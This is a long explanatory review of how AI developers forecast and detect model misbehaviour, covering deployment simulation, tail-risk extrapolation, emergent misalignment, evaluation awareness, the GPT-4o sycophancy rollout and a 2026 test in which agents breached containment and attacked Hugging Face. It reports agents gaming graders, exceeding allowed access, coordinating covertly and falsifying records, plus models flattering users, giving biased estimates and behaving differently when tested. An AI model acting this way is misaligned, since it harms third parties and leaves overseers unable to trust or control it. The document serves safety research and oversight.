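According to the paper, the team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, which OpenAI's summary calls "pre-registered" and the paper calls "outcome-blinded".

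The team later found two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look worse than it was. The estimates from the difficult prompts also contained an error. With both corrected, the simulation still scored better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team says this result should not count as confirmatory because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

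Only the March forecasts were true predictions. They did no better than assuming no change (p = 0.64), and their advantage over forecasts based on the difficult prompts could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers published their results at every stage, which is more than most developers do. But most of the evidence for deployment simulation comes from forecasts that the team made or revised after the models were already in use.

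### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new form of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. The team later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common and already known to the team when it ran the audit.

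For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The team concluded that none occurred above its threshold of about 0.003% of traffic. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 samples of that size. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. Nobody has shown that it does, and an audit is most likely to miss subtle behaviour.

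### Simulating agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other computers. If the developer lets an unreleased model run these commands for real, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Otherwise, the developer has to invent realistic responses to the commands.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared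 with 11.6% when the simulating model worked without these resources.

OpenAI has kept using these methods. It reports replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations before releasing GPT-5.5 in that model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of more serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful for choosing between the two models, but it is a forecast until someone compares it with how Astra behaved on real tasks.

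### What outsiders can do with public data

Regulators and independent researchers usually cannot see users' private conversations with a developer's models, so the OpenAI team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models.

The average error rose from 1.75-fold with private data to 2.44-fold with WildChat. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old, but it would be a weak basis for a regulator's decision.

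Estimates from the public data are least accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a larger version of the comparison with five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside auditor with this data could estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but would learn much less about an agent that works alone for hours.

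Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four developers by how often an OpenAI model judged their replies to be misaligned. Eleven of these models were also ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This could mean that everyday failures predict well how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect everyday failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. They say they don't know which explanation is right.

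### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that may not occur during testing.

The experiments relied on language models choosing their words partly at random. The same query, repeated 10,000 times, might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The chance that a query produces the harmful answer is its elicitation probability. This probability measures how close the model came to giving the harmful answer, even when it refused.

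The worst few queries often carry much of the risk, so the researchers tried to forecast how bad the worst one would be in a much larger set. They gave each query with elicitation probability p a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then

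log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solved for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Ten times as many queries have halved the number of zeros from eight to four. A developer who stopped testing at 1,000 queries would have seen nothing alarming, but the line predicts that each further tenfold increase will halve the zeros again. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten.

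The researchers tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which another model had written. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

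For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this is quicker than generating thousands of answers. However, a real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The risk can also be high when no single query is very dangerous. If someone sends 10,000 queries that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. A developer that looked only for prompts that reliably defeat its safeguards would miss this risk.

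### When the extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the queries the model would receive in deployment. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. A later test shows that the forecast can fail even when both sets of queries come from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested 11 openly available models of different sizes, and the forecast was too low for all of them.

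Their explanation is that a small test can miss a rare kind of input entirely. In one of their artificial experiments, about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts matched them well enough but gave no information about the attacks. If a model's responses to common inputs reveal little about its responses to rare ones, no statistical method that uses only the common inputs can fix this.

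A drug trial that happens to include no susceptible patients misses a Type B reaction for the same reason.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing a model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They trained models to reduce the gap between the forecast and the worst result, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The idea is appealing because drug companies have no similar option, since they cannot redesign their patients. So far, Schwarzer and Niekum have tried it only on models far smaller than frontier models. They also warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

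Other researchers have found ways to measure rare behaviour with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts by showing that checking one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. The researchers asked one small model 313 harmful questions, and its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

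To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They gave each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers from 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

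They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one question, the estimated chance rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases, none of which was written as an attack. A developer that tests one wording and finds it safe therefore still knows little about how the model will respond to other wordings of the same question.

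Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first, compared with 100 times as large in the test by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues also split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both sets. The test was therefore much easier than predicting what unfamiliar users will ask.

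Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those long replies is much longer, and one in ten of the much longer replies is extreme, then the probability of an extreme reply is one in 1,000. At each stage, the method searches near the prompts that have produced the longest replies so far.

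Using as few as 200 replies, the researchers could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model to do this. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour will happen in use. Even with more efficient sampling, forecasting that would require knowing what people will ask.

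### When the new model can do more

All these methods work best when the next model resembles the last one. Overall, capabilities have improved fairly steadily, which might suggest that developers can at least see large changes coming. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

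Scores rose faster than that with the models released in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take more than four months, but OpenAI had published Astra's system card only in September. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that OpenAI's next model roughly tied with Fable, so the faster rise wasn't limited to Anthropic.

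Particular abilities can change much more abruptly than average performance. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A developer in March could not have predicted this jump from a steady trend in an overall index.

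A model's performance also depends on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup but 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Better software can therefore make a model more capable after its release, without any retraining.

Jumps like these can make a risk profile badly understate the severity of a model's failures, even if the model misbehaves no more often. Suppose a model wrongly agrees to one in 1,000 requests for help with hacking. If it can't write a working attack, those failures do little harm. If its successor can, the same failure rate means one working attack for every 1,000 requests.

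The conditions change too, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more access. Replaying old conversations shows how the new model would answer the old model's users, but those users didn't ask it to run a company's servers because it would have done so badly. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in capability. A drug company has to run new trials when it develops a stronger compound, whereas an AI developer that relies on the previous model's record is doing something closer to extending the old drug's label to the new one.

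These methods are most useful for forecasting how often known failures will occur when the new model and its users are much like the old ones. Even then, a forecast may occasionally be off by a factor of 20 or more. There is much less evidence that the methods can find unknown kinds of failure before release, since the main example is calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about.

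For rare catastrophic failures, the extrapolations are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A high forecast gives the developer good reason to delay the release or strengthen its safeguards, but a forecast may be low because the test missed the kind of input that causes the worst failures. None of these experiments puts a reliable upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

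## Experiments that found behaviour nobody had intended

An antihistamine taken for hay fever can make the patient drowsy because the drug also acts on the brain. Similarly, AI researchers have found that training a model to do one thing can change its behaviour in situations that seemed unrelated.

### Training a model to write insecure code

In February 2025 researchers reported that a model they had taught to write insecure code had also begun praising Nazis. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe that experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

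Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended.

The researchers then asked the modified GPT-4o about other subjects. When they requested philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for a modified version of GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal a problem, so these figures are not estimates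 of how often ordinary users would see such answers.

Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. A model trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

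They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, and it did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that tested it only with such requests could have concluded that it was safe.

The results also depended on how the test was worded. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment became more common, and it appeared in some models that had shown none with the plain questions. They could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the message, so a tester who didn't know the word would probably have found nothing wrong.

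Betley and colleagues write that the original findings surprised even researchers in the field. Surprise reported afterwards is weaker evidence of unpredictability than forecasts recorded beforehand would be.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it without giving the model bad answers to copy, by letting a reasoning model write its own answers and rewarding the wrong ones. They suggest that this training drew on something the model had already learned, since a reward is only a number.

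To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million patterns, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models largely reversed the misalignment.

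A plausible explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from the text they train on. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's code resembles a villain, so training on that code may make the model more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too.

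*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that training can instead teach the model a narrow habit of writing bad code if researchers add a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Without the penalty, general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable.

This research has practical uses. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed a problem before the model's answers did. They also removed the misalignment from an insecure-code model by training it on 200 harmless examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

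### Whether it happens in realistic training

Developers who wouldn't deliberately train a product on thousands of malicious answers may cause similar behaviour by accident through reward hacking. A model does this when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of this result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

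In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this finding with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where it could frame a colleague for a crime. It did not become more misaligned in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

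They prevented most of the harm by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated, but it was about as well aligned elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code did no broad harm when the user had asked for such code. The remedy may not work for every model, because Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in theirs.

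Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Every test of whether the model had accepted this, including interviews and debates, suggested that it had. But the treatment made the problem worse. After the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

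Other realistic experiments found weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues had a model learn reward hacking on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

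Measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend heavily on how the tests are done. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. When they regraded one set of answers with different grading models and cut-offs, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless statements of unpopular taste, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A reported rate of 5% may therefore reflect only unusual training data.

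That is unlikely to explain the larger results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) reported misalignment rates of 27% to 35% after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. Nobody can yet predict which models are most at risk. Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment in more capable models, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. It also found that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

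### Whether models can recognise a test

Pre-release tests for such side effects are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. To understand this evaluation awareness, researchers need to establish both whether a model can recognise a test and whether it then behaves differently. There is much more evidence on recognition.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well models distinguish tests from real conversations, using 1,000 records from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine frontier models scored 0.83 on it, and 0.95 on tasks where a model works as an agent. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

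In their updated benchmark, Li and colleagues measured scores from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The scores depend partly on which questions researchers ask. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower on a fixed set of questions than on questions chosen for each model.

Many of the tests that developers rely on are much easier for models to recognise as tests. In their forecasting work, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce transcripts in traditional tests and in real conversations. They used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify the transcripts and to look for signs of test awareness in the model's written reasoning.

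| What the researchers measured | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labelled the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasoned about how it was being overseen or scored | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. When the team replayed real conversations instead of using traditional tests, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

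The figure of nearly 100% measures what a model can work out when someone shows it a finished transcript and asks. It doesn't show that the model reached the same conclusion while doing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out this limitation.

Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the matter either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish tests from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did.

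Models' awareness of being tested has already left developers without some test results. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for a similar reason.

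### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different problem. In its experiments, a user asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. In one case, a total under 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and lowered its estimate step by step to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

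The researchers repeated the experiment on some of the models and added a sentence telling them that the prompt was a test. The bias shrank greatly in almost all of them and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7. The effect may be smaller when a model recognises a test by itself, because an explicit announcement could also prompt it to take more care.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that models misbehaved covertly more often after researchers removed passages about being tested from the models' reasoning. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal patterns related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more. Those patterns may do other things as well, so this is suggestive evidence that the model had behaved better because it recognised tests.

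Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was checking its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was checking its limits. Developers therefore cannot correct their test results by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use.

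### What blinding does in a drug trial

A drug's chemistry is the same inside a clinical trial as outside it, but patients and doctors respond to being in a trial. Patients who expect relief are more likely to report it, and doctors who know which patients received the new drug may look harder for improvement. Where possible, researchers therefore use blinding, which means neither patients nor doctors know who received the new drug.

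The patients still know they are in a trial, and they may take their pills more regularly because someone is checking. Abdelnabi and Salem compare test awareness in models to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they are being studied. The effect influences both groups in a drug trial, so much of it cancels out when researchers compare them.

AI developers often can't make such a comparison. They want to know how often a model will misbehave in use, and if it behaves better during tests, their estimate will be too low by an unknown amount. Comparing a new model with an old one solves the problem only if both respond to tests in the same way. If the new model is better at recognising tests, it could look safer even if it misbehaves just as often in use.

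An AI tester therefore has to hide from the model that it is being tested, which is more than blinding usually requires. Replaying real conversations comes close to achieving this, but they seldom include the situations that worry developers most, such as an opportunity to sabotage a safety project, and those situations are hard to invent convincingly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

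Another approach is to alter a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add a certain kind of label to its code during tests but not in real use. The method made the model leave out the labels during a test, as it would in real use. This is a promising counterpart to blinding, but the researchers knew what the correct result was because they had trained the difference in behaviour themselves. A developer would not know how a frontier model behaves when unobserved, so it would be hard to tell whether the method had worked.

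### Whether surprises become predictable

Drug researchers now routinely test for toxic effects that once came as a surprise, and AI developers may be able to do the same. Research on emergent misalignment supports this view, because within about 18 months of the first report, researchers had a plausible mechanism, an early warning sign and remedies that work in at least some models. Developers who fine-tune a model on flawed data now know to look for the effect.

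However, understanding one failure doesn't necessarily reveal the next. The bias in *Value Leakage* became known in July 2026, after all this work. Recent system cards for Claude models had reported high honesty overall, but *Value Leakage* found dishonest answers from the same models in most of its tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI, and it mostly failed to disclose that the choice of company had influenced its estimate.

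The bias appears only when someone compares answers to two versions of the question, so an audit that examines conversations one at a time would miss it, however many it examined. That may be part of why Williams and colleagues knew of no significant new misalignment besides calculator hacking.

Nobody has measured how many new kinds of failure each generation of models brings, though this would help developers decide how far to trust their current tests. To measure it, researchers would have to search successive models with the same methods and effort, and agree on what counts as a new kind of failure.

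The number of published discoveries doesn't measure how common unintended behaviour is, because it depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish. A team that trains a model on bad car advice and sees nothing strange has less reason to write a paper than one whose model recommends robbing a bank. Many of the experiments also use small open models, because researchers need access to the weights, and test them on tasks designed to expose a problem. Betley, Treutlein and their colleagues caution that the biases they found were often small and that they did not test high-stakes work.

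Doctors have a similar difficulty with published case reports of side effects, which can establish that a drug can cause a reaction but not how many other patients took it without harm.

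## What incidents at leading developers show about prevention

A detailed case report can show whether a doctor missed a warning. Similarly, a detailed account of an AI incident lets outsiders ask which precautions the developer had in place, whether anyone already knew about this kind of failure, and whether testing could have caught it. They can also ask who noticed the failure, how long that took, and which ordinary practice would have prevented it or limited the damage.

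### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

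OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It had also run safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, and experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. A small number of users had then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

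Sycophancy was a well-known failure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had found it in five leading AI assistants, and had found that people sometimes preferred a sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it.

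The A/B test was a poor substitute because users may enjoy sycophancy. OpenAI had also begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it thinks this helped cause the problem. Training and the final check therefore both relied on user approval, so a model that training had made more sycophantic was likely to pass the check.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. That interaction would have been hard to predict, but testers could probably have found the problem without predicting it by comparing how the old and new models answered users with bad plans. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

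The company noticed the problem quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday monitoring and user feedback had shown the fault clearly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A slower rollout could have limited the number of people affected. If OpenAI had started with 1% of its weekly users, about five million people would have received the update instead of up to 500 million. But this would have helped only if someone had examined the conversations. The A/B test had already given the model to a small group, and OpenAI had mostly learned that those users liked it.

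### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done.

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without some of its usual safeguards.

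Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used for such an attack. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to pass anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes without attacking anything.

The agents could have passed by submitting those codes. But they had read a paper about the test, and their written reasoning shows they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, even though they recognised this was outside their task. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for answers. The difference matters little for prevention, because a secure barrier would have stopped the agents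 in either case.

The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet and used software to monitor them for suspicious activity. It had turned off the filters that block hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, so preventing harm depended heavily on containment.

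The containment had an opening, a server from which the agents could download software. OpenAI's report describes more than two months of trouble with that server.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other on the server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test but advised that it need not stop |
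| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server, fixed known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved. The agents' attack on OpenAI itself triggered the alert that led to this discovery.

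In early July, staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, but the agents found others. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Developers already knew that models cheat on tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

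The creators of the hacking test had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. In OpenAI's own runs, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them would have removed much of the incentive to cheat, although it can be hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one.

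A review of the models' training could have given more warning. When OpenAI searched the records afterwards, it found that the models had cheated more and probed forbidden systems more often as training went on, although by then the researchers knew what to look for.

Testing single agents would probably have missed the scale of the danger. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined the attack. Statistical limits such as the rule of three assume independent trials, but here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

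OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says using its product's standing instructions can reduce the models' tendency to attack forbidden systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. Both claims are plausible, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the breach, and OpenAI did not ask the outside investigators to assess its safeguards.

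Monitoring may also become harder. The agents expected a grader to read their records, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one falsified action. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on the company's premises and had more material than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably. The detailed claims about motives are therefore less certain than the basic facts about the message board and the break-in.

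### Whether the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably".

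These two claims are compatible. A zoo may not be able to predict what an escaped tiger will do, but it can foresee that a tiger will escape through an open gate. Bonta's argument depends on whether OpenAI should have known that the containment was inadequate, and the events of May and June are his best evidence that it should have.

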